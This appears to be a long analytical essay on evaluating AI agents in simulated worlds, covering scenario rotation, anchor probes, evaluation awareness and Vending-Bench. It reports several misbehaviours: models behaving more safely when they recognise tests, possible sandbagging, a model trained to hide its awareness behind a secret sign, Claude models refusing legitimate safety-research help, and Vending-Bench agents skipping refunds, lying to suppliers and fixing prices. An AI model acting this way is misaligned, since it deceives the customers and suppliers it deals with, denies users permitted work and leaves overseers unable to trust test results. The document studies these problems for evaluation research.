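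The seed also includes a variety setting. At a value of 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios has ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each, so a reader who sees only "50 scenarios" will overestimate how much evidence there is.

The seed lets others repeat the procedure, but it doesn't give them the same test, because Bloom writes new scenarios each time. The differences between sets were mostly small in these experiments. For someone to check a particular result, though, the evaluator also needs to publish:

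- the generated scenarios and transcripts
- the exact version of every model involved
- the number of sets and how much the results varied between them

Publishing all this lets developers practise on it, so it is probably best to wait until the scenarios have been retired. The seed is harder to handle, because anyone who has it can generate as many similar scenarios as they like, and an evaluator who wants to keep testing the same thing can't retire the seed.

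### Variety in animal research

Animal research offers an analogy for why varied scenarios might help even if none ever leaked. Laboratories have traditionally kept procedures, housing and breeding as uniform as possible because, as Karp (2018) explains in *Reproducible preclinical research*, this reduces variability and makes an experiment more sensitive. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, used data from 440 studies of 13 treatments to simulate the alternative. For cooling as a treatment for stroke, when all 24 animals in a simulated study came from one laboratory, the 95% confidence interval contained the best estimate of the true effect only 48% of the time. Spreading the 24 animals over two laboratories raised this to 73%, and over four to 87%. Using more animals from one laboratory lowered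 it, because the interval narrowed around that laboratory's own result. The variety here came from pooling laboratories, but *The Snark was a Boojum* describes experiments that deliberately varied how animals were reared and got more stable results and fewer false positives. In very small studies of 12 animals, however, going from one laboratory to three raised the share of missed effects from 30% to 36%. If scenarios are like laboratories, ten runs in each of ten scenarios will tell an evaluator more about a treasurer than 100 runs in one. None of these studies tested a language model, though, and the size of the benefit could be quite different.

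### Anchor probes

Rotation makes it harder to compare results over time. If one model takes this year's test and another takes next year's, the gap between their scores reflects differences in the tests as well as the models. The Concordia organisers faced a similar problem within a single contest. They considered raw scores incomparable because the settings varied at random, so they ranked agents by Elo. Rescaling the scores from 0 to 1 gave them a common range but couldn't make the scenarios equally hard. The average score was close to 0.9 in one scenario but fairly low in most.

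The simplest solution is to run the old model on the new scenarios as well. This costs more, and it is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the old model. A cheaper solution is to include some anchor probes, which stay the same in every edition of the test. Exam boards similarly reuse a few questions to put different years' papers on one scale.

Suppose an evaluator tests model A in spring and model B in autumn. Each test uses a different set of 400 scenarios and the same 100 anchors. A model's score is the share of scenarios that the treasurer handles honestly.

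| | Model A, spring | Model B, autumn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating scenarios | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Anchors | 40% | 42% | 2 points |

Without the anchors, B looks much more honest. With them, the estimate is

difference in difficulty = 15 − 2 = 13 points

so most of the gap may exist because the autumn scenarios were easier.

Both models faced the same anchors, so how firmly the evaluator can say this depends on how they did on each one. Suppose they got the same result on 90 anchors, while B alone passed six and A alone passed four. The gap between their anchor scores then has a margin of error of about 6 points, so B is probably between 4 points worse and 8 points better than A. The 13-point estimate for difficulty has a margin of about 9 points, because it also includes the uncertainty in the rotating scores. If we instead treated the two sets of anchor results as independent,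 the margin on their gap would be about 14 points, and B could still be 15 points better.

The calculation assumes that a difference between the models shows up equally in the anchors and in the rotating scenarios. That assumption will fail if, for example, the anchors are all about merchants and the autumn scenarios are mostly about cousins.

A more serious weakness is that anchors are fixed probes, so they have the same exposure that rotation is meant to avoid. Suppose that B's developer had trained on similar letters, and that this added 8 points to B's anchor score. Without that training, B would have scored 34% on the anchors, 6 points below A. The autumn set would then have been 21 points easier, and B would be worse than A despite appearing to have improved.

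An evaluator can limit the damage by keeping the anchors secret and replacing only a few each round, so that consecutive editions always share some. Errors still accumulate across editions. If each link between consecutive editions has an independent margin of error of 6 points, a comparison across four links has a margin of about 12. Bloom can produce simple anchors, since it has an option for fixed, single-turn prompts.

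In an open-ended world, the same letter becomes a different test once the towns have diverged. An evaluator could therefore deliver the anchors on day 1, in separate short runs that all start from the same saved file, and use the long runs only for the rotating scenarios.

### What a template can't ask

Rotation is most useful against premise 1, the claim that models overfit. A scenario that no developer has seen can't have leaked, and developers can't have used scores on old scenarios to pick the version that happens to do best on new ones. New neighbours expose an agent that has adapted to the old ones. Look-alike training is harder to counter. More honeypots of the same type would not have revealed the limits of Claude Sonnet 4's improvement, so an evaluator has to change the template as well as the scenario.

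Rotation helps less against premise 2, that models recognise fixed probes as tests. It stops a model from recognising a particular letter, but a new letter may still look like a test. Gupta and colleagues found that four of their 16 models repeatedly showed signs of recognising Bloom's scenarios as evaluations. Rotation also does not address premise 3, because five new probes take up as much of the town's 30 days as five old ones.

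Premise 4 is about unanticipated behaviour, which these methods are limited by design in capturing. Bloom needs a description of the behaviour before it can write a scenario. Alem rewards a fixed list of achievements, including 27 for coordination, so a team that invented another way of working together would earn nothing extra for it. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for discovering behaviours and Bloom for measuring how common they are.

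Reading the transcripts from a templated scenario can still turn up a surprise. In the test of whether models favour their own work, Claude Sonnet 4 became less biased when it had more time to reason. It did this by more often pointing out the conflict of interest and declining to judge its own entry, rather than by choosing more evenly among the options. The score alone would have shown only that the bias had fallen.

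The same could happen in the town, with a worse result. If the probe requires only six recorded votes, a treasurer that forges the missing votes and pays the merchant will pass, and the same method will work for all 1,000 letters from the template.

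## Evaluation awareness in scripted and free-running worlds

Premise 2 of the argument against standardising is that models recognise fixed probes as tests. If they recognise fresh probes just as easily, an evaluator gains little by refusing to standardise, and the problem lies with probes or simulated worlds in general.

### Three things a model can recognise

| What the model recognises | Example in the town | Where it comes from |
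|---|---|---|
| A familiar probe | The treasurer's model met the merchant's letter in training | Repeating the probe |
| Features typical of tests | A stranger offers a quick profit for breaking the one rule in the prompt | Any scripted event, old or new |
| An artificial world | Nobody in the town ever eats, and the grain price repeats every 30 days | Simulation, with or without probes |

Rotating the scenarios helps only with probes the agent has seen before. A new scripted event can still look like a test, because test-writers tend to give the agent a clear rule and a good reason to break it, on a day when nothing else happens. In free-running simulations too, the agent may notice that the world is artificial.

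An agent can also show simulation awareness, which means noticing that its world is unreal without suspecting a test. It may believe it is in a game, as models have sometimes seemed to in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. An agent acting as treasurer has less reason to be honest if it thinks it is in a game and more if it suspects a test, so the two kinds of awareness could push the measured rate of misconduct in opposite directions. A prompt that offers agents an arson tool, as Emergence World's did, could encourage either kind of awareness.

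There is good evidence that models can recognise a test they haven't seen before. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 working on a range of evaluations and asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to distinguish them from real ChatGPT conversations. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every evaluation category as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations.

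Two of the test sets were private to OpenAI, where the researchers work, and the copies recognised those as easily as the public ones. The copies' reasoning mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, which keeping the questions secret would not have hidden. A letter to a treasurer might be harder to recognise as a test than an exam question, but not merely because it was kept secret.

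### Mentions, questions and a secret sign

How often a model recognises a test depends heavily on how the evaluator measures it. Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2's transcripts from alignment evaluations, which in this case looked for scheming and for cheating on tasks:

| Measure | Alignment evaluations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy, when asked, calls the transcript an evaluation | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
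| The model's reasoning discusses how it is overseen | 62–76% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment evaluation | 1–27% | 0.018% |

Spontaneous mentions of being tested are the easiest sign of evaluation awareness to count. A second model reads the reasoning the tested model wrote before answering and flags any remark about being in a test. This doesn't disturb the run, but it misses any recognition the model doesn't write down, so the count is a lower bound. The counts are often tiny. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the rate of such remarks was below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

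If a model's output doesn't mention whether it is being tested, evaluators can ask it directly, but the question puts the idea into its prompt. A treasurer agent that answers "yes, that was a test" on day 13 may not have thought so when it replied to the merchant on day 12.

The two methods can give opposite results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results that the UK government's AI Security Institute obtained for two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned a test in 11.0% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2.3%. But when the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. An evaluator who had counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

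Mentions might also become more common as a scenario becomes more realistic, since a model may need to reason about a doubtful case but not an obvious one.

Researchers have therefore tried to read awareness from a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal states of six open-weight models on prompts announcing a real user and prompts announcing an evaluator. They used each model's difference between the two to score other prompts as more or less test-like.

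Researchers usually judge such scores by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. All six models exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. Yet the scores barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations no higher than 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness.

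The results don't establish that the models recognised the tests without saying so. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from recorded chats, which differ in many ways besides whether they are tests. A detector could use those differences to tell them apart even if the model had concluded nothing about its situation.

To check a detector of unspoken evaluation awareness, researchers need a model that shows in some other way when it believes it is being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues built such a "model organism", a model trained to have a property researchers want to study. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it on edited transcripts so that it would stop discussing tests in its reasoning but still put § in its answer.

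The sign worked well on ordinary exam questions. When a system prompt identified the organism as one of the fictional models, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU and in 14.8% of real chats. It used the sign on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, but on 94.3% when told it was being evaluated. When told it was not being evaluated, it used the sign less than 1% of the time almost everywhere.

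Donnelly and colleagues then tried three families of internal detectors, without information about what the sign meant. The best version of each family reached a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and each performed close to chance on at least one set. So these detectors are not yet reliable, even for a model that reacts to fairly obvious cues.

The organism itself is also of limited use for agent worlds. In a set of workplace scenarios that tempt an agent into misconduct, the organism almost never used the sign, even when the prompt said it was being evaluated. Its training consisted mostly of benchmark-style questions, and what it learned didn't carry over to agents using tools.

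### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

When a model suspects it is being tested, evaluators will also want to know what made it suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the task from the environment around it.

The main question was whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The tests covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario combined a research goal with a method, and specified whether the model's replacement was at stake and whether a user was present. For example, the task might be to produce training data that would make the model's successor less inclined to report wrongdoing.

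The researchers used the auditing tool Petri, but without enough guidance its auditing model tended to supply suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. So they studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, communicates with its underlying model, and built a simulated version with a fixed set of similar tools.

They then assembled three sets of transcripts:

- real sessions in which the institute's own staff had used Claude Code
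- simulated sessions on the same tasks, which a language model had summarised from the real sessions
- simulated sessions on the sabotage scenarios

The real and simulated sessions on the same tasks differ mainly in their environment. If models can't tell them apart, the simulated environment isn't revealing that they are being tested. If they can still identify the sabotage scenarios, they must be recognising them from the task.

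When shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation, most models did worse than chance on the ordinary tasks. The best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. On the sabotage scenarios, every model that took this test judged the simulated session more test-like than the real one. Their explanations often cited an unusually sensitive situation and unusually high stakes.

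This is good evidence that a simulated environment can be realistic enough for a coding task. However, Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, while each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself, so differences in style between the models could have helped or misled them. The institute's staff may also use Claude Code for rather different work from what other people use it for.

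Souly and colleagues argue that some of the remaining awareness may be unavoidable. Few models have yet had the chance to sabotage safety research at an AI company, so a model given that chance has reason to suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* supports this, reporting that awareness in several open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was.

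Awareness that comes from the task need not spoil the result if real work of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious, since it would then behave similarly in both. Anyone who looks after money receives offers that are too good to be true, so a treasurer that thinks the merchant's letter may be a trap is responding sensibly. But it is hard to check whether real cases would arouse as much suspicion as staged ones before there are any real cases.

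Across all the scenarios, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

These mentions were hard to count because the model playing the user could rewind the conversation and try a different approach, and often did so when the tested model voiced suspicion. The last version therefore contained fewer mentions than the earlier ones. The researchers reported separate figures for the last version, any version, and the average over all versions. The same problem would arise if an evaluator reloaded the town's saved file whenever the treasurer became suspicious and reported only the runs that reached day 30.

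The study found no sabotage. An automatic judge flagged a few cases, but the researchers dismissed every one they reviewed by hand. They warn that the tests could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it.

In the test, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 also refused similar help twice during the institute's real work, once when a researcher only wanted some text formatted. These two cases show that at least one behaviour from the test also occurs outside it, though they are too few to show that the rates match.

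### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Recognising an evaluation would do little harm if models behaved the same way regardless. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving 17 models harmful requests wrapped in a role-play meant to get round their safety training. Some prompts gave full details of the evaluation. Others gave some background and encouraged the model to consider whether it was being tested, and some of these also included a memory of its five most recent evaluation records.

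Each cell below gives the share of safe answers, followed in brackets by the share in which the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told of the evaluation | Encouraged to consider it | Encouraged, with memory of past tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% (3%) | 100% (94%) | 62% (14%) | 93% (55%) |
| Mistral Large | 3% (0%) | 78% (74%) | 6% (13%) | 92% (97%) |
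| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% (0%) | 10% (1%) | 5% (0%) | 23% (0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% (6%) | 34% (80%) | 2% (55%) | 7% (92%) |

For DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, safety and recognition rose together, as they generally did across the models. But the other two rows give us reason to doubt that recognition is the whole explanation. With a memory of past tests, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned an evaluation 92% of the time but gave safe answers only 7% of the time. Llama became safer without ever mentioning an evaluation. It may have recognised the test without saying so, or the memory of past tests may have affected its answers in some other way.

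The condition with full details also told models the theme of the evaluation and how it would be scored, so it probably overstates the effect of merely suspecting a test.

Other evidence links awareness to better behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far models' own values bias their answers, and reports that telling models they were in an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all those tested. According to Bharadwaj's summary, a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their safety scores.

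*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. The natural interpretation is that suspicion had been improving its behaviour.

But suppressing a feature can do more than remove suspicion. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the internal units in QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, that were most closely associated with mentions of a test, and held them at their usual level. The mentions nearly disappeared, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

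They then looked only at questions where the model never mentioned a test, before or after the change. Refusals still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, but only to 54.5% when the researchers altered randomly chosen units instead. They estimate that the loss of explicit mentions of tests explains only 4–10% of the overall fall, and possibly none of it. About half of the fall occurred because the altered units also contribute directly to refusal. The rest could be due to unspoken awareness or other internal changes. An experiment that seems to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested may therefore also directly reduce its tendency to refuse.

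Donnelly and colleagues cite further results for and against the view that evaluation awareness changes models' behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that inserting or deleting reasoning about a test changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff made similar edits with open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A sentence such as "this is probably a test" may reflect a suspicion that has already affected the answer, in which case deleting the sentence would change little. Telling a model about the evaluation gives it new information, which could easily have a larger effect. The experiments also differ in the models and behaviours they tested. Refusing a harmful request is a single decision, and none of these experiments tested anything like the treasurer's honesty, which has to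 last for 30 days.

Evaluators should therefore expect evaluation awareness to make some models look safer than they are, but they shouldn't assume that it always does or that they know how large the effect is.

### From 9.2% to 3.8% without any improvement

Suppose the treasurer misbehaves in 2% of the probes it recognises and 20% of those it doesn't. The measured rate is

measured rate = r × 2% + (1 − r) × 20%

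where r is the share of probes it recognises. If the treasurer recognises 60% of them, the measured rate is 1.2% + 8% = 9.2%. If its successor recognises 90% but is otherwise identical, the rate is 1.8% + 2% = 3.8%. The developer could report that misconduct had fallen by more than half, although the successor would behave exactly as before in any situation it didn't recognise.

Throwing out every transcript in which the model mentions a test still leaves those in which it recognises the test silently. Suppose the successor mentions a test in half of the probes it recognises, or 45% of all probes. The remaining 55% consist of 45 points in which it recognises the test silently and 10 points in which it does not recognise it. The misconduct rate among them is (45 × 2% + 10 × 20%) / 55, or about 5.3%, which is still far below the 20% rate in unrecognised probes.

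The rate in real use may not be 20% either. If the treasurer mistakes 30% of real offers for tests, it will misbehave on 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6% of real offers. The unrecognised probes may also differ from the others, perhaps because the evaluator made the temptation subtler. Behaviour on them would then be a poor guide to what the model would have done on the obvious probes had it not recognised them.

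Another approach is to measure changes in behaviour instead of absolute rates. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues did this at the UK AI Security Institute with 23 models in 11 simulated environments. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the environments independently, collected over 600,000 samples, and estimated how much each feature changed the odds of misconduct.

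Their reason was that an absolute rate has too many possible explanations. A model that resists shutdown may want to preserve itself, or the researchers may have built a scenario that would push a model to do almost anything. If resistance rises when the model is under threat, self-preservation becomes a more likely explanation. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. A hint that humans would review its actions was not among them, though such a hint is not the same as a test.

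Relative rates do help with awareness, but only if the model recognises both versions of a scenario equally often. Suppose that a threat of replacement doubles the treasurer's misconduct:

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct when it recognises the probe | 1% | 2% |
| Misconduct when it doesn't | 10% | 20% |
| Measured rate if it recognises 60% of both versions | 4.6% | 9.2% |
| Measured rate if it recognises 60% without the threat and 90% with it | 4.6% | 3.8% |

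If the model recognises both versions as tests equally often, the evaluator correctly finds that the threat doubles misconduct. But the threat seems to make the treasurer slightly more honest when the recognition rates differ. Such a difference is plausible, because Souly and colleagues found that a threat of replacement generally made Opus 4.5 more suspicious. An evaluator who compares two versions of a scenario should therefore also compare how often the model recognises each one as a test.

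### Telling the agent

Evaluators can avoid guessing whether an agent has recognised an evaluation by telling it that it is in one, as Kapoor and colleagues did in the App Store experiment. They reasoned that success, in this case getting an app into Apple's store, shows a capability whether or not the agent believes it is being evaluated.

This works because an agent can't publish an app unless it is capable of doing so, even if it knows it is being tested. Failure is harder to interpret, since a model that knows about a test may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. But successes matter most for an early warning about what agents can do.

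The same reply fails for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A treasurer that refuses the merchant after the evaluator has announced a test shows only that it can refuse. In the example above, telling every model that it is being tested would raise recognition to 100% and produce a measured misbehaviour rate of 2% for both generations. The comparison would be fair, but it would not measure how the treasurer behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, which is when it misbehaves ten times as often.

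Disclosure is less of a problem when the agent misbehaves anyway. The App Store agent made up a telephone number despite having been told about the evaluation. If knowing about a test usually improves conduct, misconduct by an agent that knows is, if anything, stronger evidence of a problem. The exception would be an agent that breaks a rule because it thinks nothing in a test can do harm.

The opposite approach is to tell the model that it isn't being tested. Fan and colleagues tried this with models that had a memory of past tests, and DeepSeek-V3's share of safe answers fell from 93% to 74%. That was still higher than the 55% under the plain prompt, so the false assurance only partly worked. It may also work less well over time, because a model that has read about such experiments could take an unprompted assurance as a sign of a test.

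### Towns without a merchant

Taking the probes out of the town removes the scripted events that a model is most likely to recognise, but the town is just as artificial without them. Agents can still notice that the weather never changes or that nobody has a childhood. If one agent tells the others that they are living in a simulation, the idea could spread through their memories, much as the nonexistent contact list did in the AI Village.

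A long run also makes probes easier to recognise, because the treasurer still has its notes from day 12 in memory when the next probe arrives. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, models with a memory of past tests were on average 2.3 times as likely to recognise an evaluation, whereas a memory of ordinary conversations had no comparable effect. Five probes in one run may therefore produce one fairly natural response and four from an increasingly suspicious model. An evaluator with enough resources would do better to put a single probe in each of five runs.

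This is a real drawback of scripting events, but it has little to do with reusing the script. Williams and colleagues test models with a method they call deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply to the fixed opening of a real conversation with an earlier model. An evaluator could give every model the same openings, which would make the test about as standardised as possible. Yet on all three measures of awareness, the rates for GPT-5.2 in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

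Premise 2 is therefore right that models recognise many tests, but standardisation does not cause most of this recognition. An evaluator can standardise inputs without making them look staged if they come from real use. A newly written merchant in an unstandardised town may look just as staged as the old one.

The method is harder to apply to agents, because their next action depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools for coding agents at OpenAI. A judge that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to:

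- the original conversation
- the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool results
- read-only connections to network services

An evaluator of open-ended worlds could borrow real invoices and correspondence in the same way. But there are no records of ten AI agents sharing a treasury in ordinary use that the evaluator could continue from. Real records are also unlikely to contain the rare, high-stakes temptations that evaluators most want to study. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million.

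## Whether a fixed world can still produce unanticipated behaviour

Premise 3 is that fixed probes crowd out unanticipated behaviour. In its simplest version, they do this by taking up the agents' time and the evaluator's attention.

Chen and colleagues make a stronger argument. They complain that most simulations treat the environment as a backdrop, and that agents only get better at tasks somebody else chose. They want designers to aim for unpredictability and to judge agents partly on whether they reshape or outgrow the task. They also want evaluations to put more weight on discovering behaviour that nobody anticipated. If they are right, a fixed world has a more serious problem than a shortage of time, because its agents can only find what the designers put there.

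That depends on what the designers have fixed.

### Fixing events and fixing actions

An evaluator can fix the events an agent faces or the actions it can take in response. Suppose the merchant's letter reaches the treasurer on day 12 of every run, in the same words. In one town, the treasurer must choose "pay" or "refuse". In another, it can write back, haggle, ask a neighbour for advice, search the records for the merchant's name, or forge the missing votes.

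In the first town, five such probes have 2⁵ = 32 possible outcomes, and the evaluator could list them all before the run. Rewriting the letters every month would not add more outcomes. The second town uses the same letters, but no list of its possible outcomes would be complete.

Probes probably take up little of the agents' time. At 50 model calls a day for 30 days, the treasurer has 1,500 calls. Five probes at 20 calls each would use 100 of them, or about 7%, and the other nine agents would lose less. The indirect effects could be larger, since the agents may talk about nothing else for a week if the treasury is 200 coins short. The evaluator's attention is harder to quantify.

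A good test of premise 3 would be a world that fixes the goal, the score and many of the events but leaves the agents' actions open. A simulated vending-machine business is close to such a world.

### A simulated year in the snack trade

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, built Vending-Bench to find out whether an agent could stay coherent over a very long task. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year.

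In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), one of the company's founders, says the agent can send and read email, search the internet, check its balance and send money. It can also restock the vending machine, set prices, view the inventory and collect the cash. Software simulates the shoppers and the people who answer the emails. A run lasts about 2,000 turns, more than ten times as long as runs in the other benchmarks in his comparison.

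According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is the agent's money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The second version added suppliers who try to exploit the agent, deliveries that arrive late or not at all, and customers who demand refunds. These planned events are much like probes, except that the benchmark doesn't score the agent's response to each one.

Vending-Bench 2 has a single success score, so it does not meet the definition of an open-ended agent world. That makes it more useful here, because if premise 3 is true, a world like this should produce even fewer surprises than the exam town.

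In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents run vending machines at the same location, and each tries to finish with the most money. They can email one another, trade goods and undercut each other's prices.

### What happened to Bonnie's $3.50

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the solo version with an average of $8,017.59, above the previous record of $5,478.16. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' report, describes how it made the money.

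A simulated customer called Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, and the agent promised her a $3.50 refund but never paid it. In the reasoning Petersson reproduces, the agent called the plan not to pay dishonest, noted that answering further emails would cost more than the refund, decided to pay, and then reconsidered. At the end of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

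The agent also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, though it was also ordering from others, and got 40% off. It quoted offers from rival suppliers that did not exist. In the Arena, it persuaded three other agents to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and when one of them ran out of stock, it sold that agent goods at a markup of 22% to 75%.

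Petersson told his audience, "We didn't design for this to happen, but it happened anyway." This is mostly fair, but the design contributed more to the behaviour than he implied. The prompt told the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, and the refund demands were a planned feature. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), about the company's seven real vending machines, already listed deception and scamming customers among the behaviours to watch for. Someone had also expected some kind of unfairness in the Arena, since by May 2026 at the latest it had a tool for reporting another agent's unfair behaviour.

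The company had therefore anticipated misconduct in general, but it had not planned to elicit these particular acts, and the benchmark did not measure them. The cartel is a clearer example of unanticipated behaviour than the unpaid refund, because an agent can respond to a customer's request for $3.50 in only a few ways.

Andon Labs found this misconduct by reading the logs. It was not visible in the score, because an unpaid refund raises the final balance just as a cheaper crate of crisps does. Anyone who read only the leaderboard would have thought the agent was a better shopkeeper. Premise 3 is partly right here, because a fixed score can make readers less curious about how agents behave, even when it doesn't change the behaviour.

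### From the first cartel to 9 in 12

Once Andon Labs knew which behaviours to look for, it checked every new model for them. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and that the company found none of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour.

Opus 4.8 surprised its testers in a different way, by running its business badly. It sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. Petersson says the drop was so unexpected that the team first suspected a fault in the benchmark. He now attributes it to Anthropic's decision to remove some training in business skills. The company had earlier guessed that the model reasoned at such length that it kept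 overflowing its working memory. That could also be true, and the model did do better with less reasoning.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in which Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to fix prices, and GPT-5.5 never did. In business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

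These 24 runs are better evidence than the five in the Arena, but still not strong. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But even after the company adjusted for that difference, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was more than twice that of Opus 4.8, so email volume doesn't fully explain the gap.

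Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. It would therefore have passed a pass-or-fail test about insurance, although it was organising cartels elsewhere without encouragement. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, and warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

Claude Opus 5 set a record among Claude models in July. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the model's average balance in the solo version as $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) mistakenly reports that figure as the model's profit in the competitive version.

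TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* relays the company's findings from the competition. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds. It once noticed that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar deals. The truce counts may not be directly comparable, because an agent that joins more truces has more to break.

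TechFeed points out that Anthropic had just reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The two findings needn't conflict, because a model can be honest in a standard audit and dishonest with wholesalers. But an evaluator who relied on the audit might miss much of that dishonesty.

By September, the unexpected behaviour had changed again. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers, though they did not collude. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories and misled suppliers about terms already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and made it a written policy not to mention them.

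Collusion may have stopped because the models were less inclined to it, or because their developers had trained them on similar situations, which Andon Labs had by then been describing publicly for seven months. Either way, the same fixed benchmark still produced tricks that were not on February's list.

### Customers who don't exist

The agents often described the business as simulated. Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time". Fable 5 considered keeping money it owed a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

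This simulation awareness didn't always make the agents behave worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes considered whether the simulation might punish collusion, and at least once it turned down a deal as "probably against the rules". Andon Labs noticed that when Opus 4.8 behaved well, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it because it could pass as "market stabilization".

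So the unpaid refunds are weak evidence of how any of these models would treat a real customer like Bonnie. They show that a model told to do whatever it takes may cheat people it thinks are imaginary. That would be harmless if models could always tell which people are imaginary, but according to TechFeed, Petersson says nobody has established that they can. An agent that mistook a real shop for a simulated one might keep money it owed to real customers.

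A less standardised version of the benchmark would have the same weakness, because having the simulated Bonnie complain about a different snack each time would not make her any more real.

### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses, where the customers are certainly not part of a simulation.

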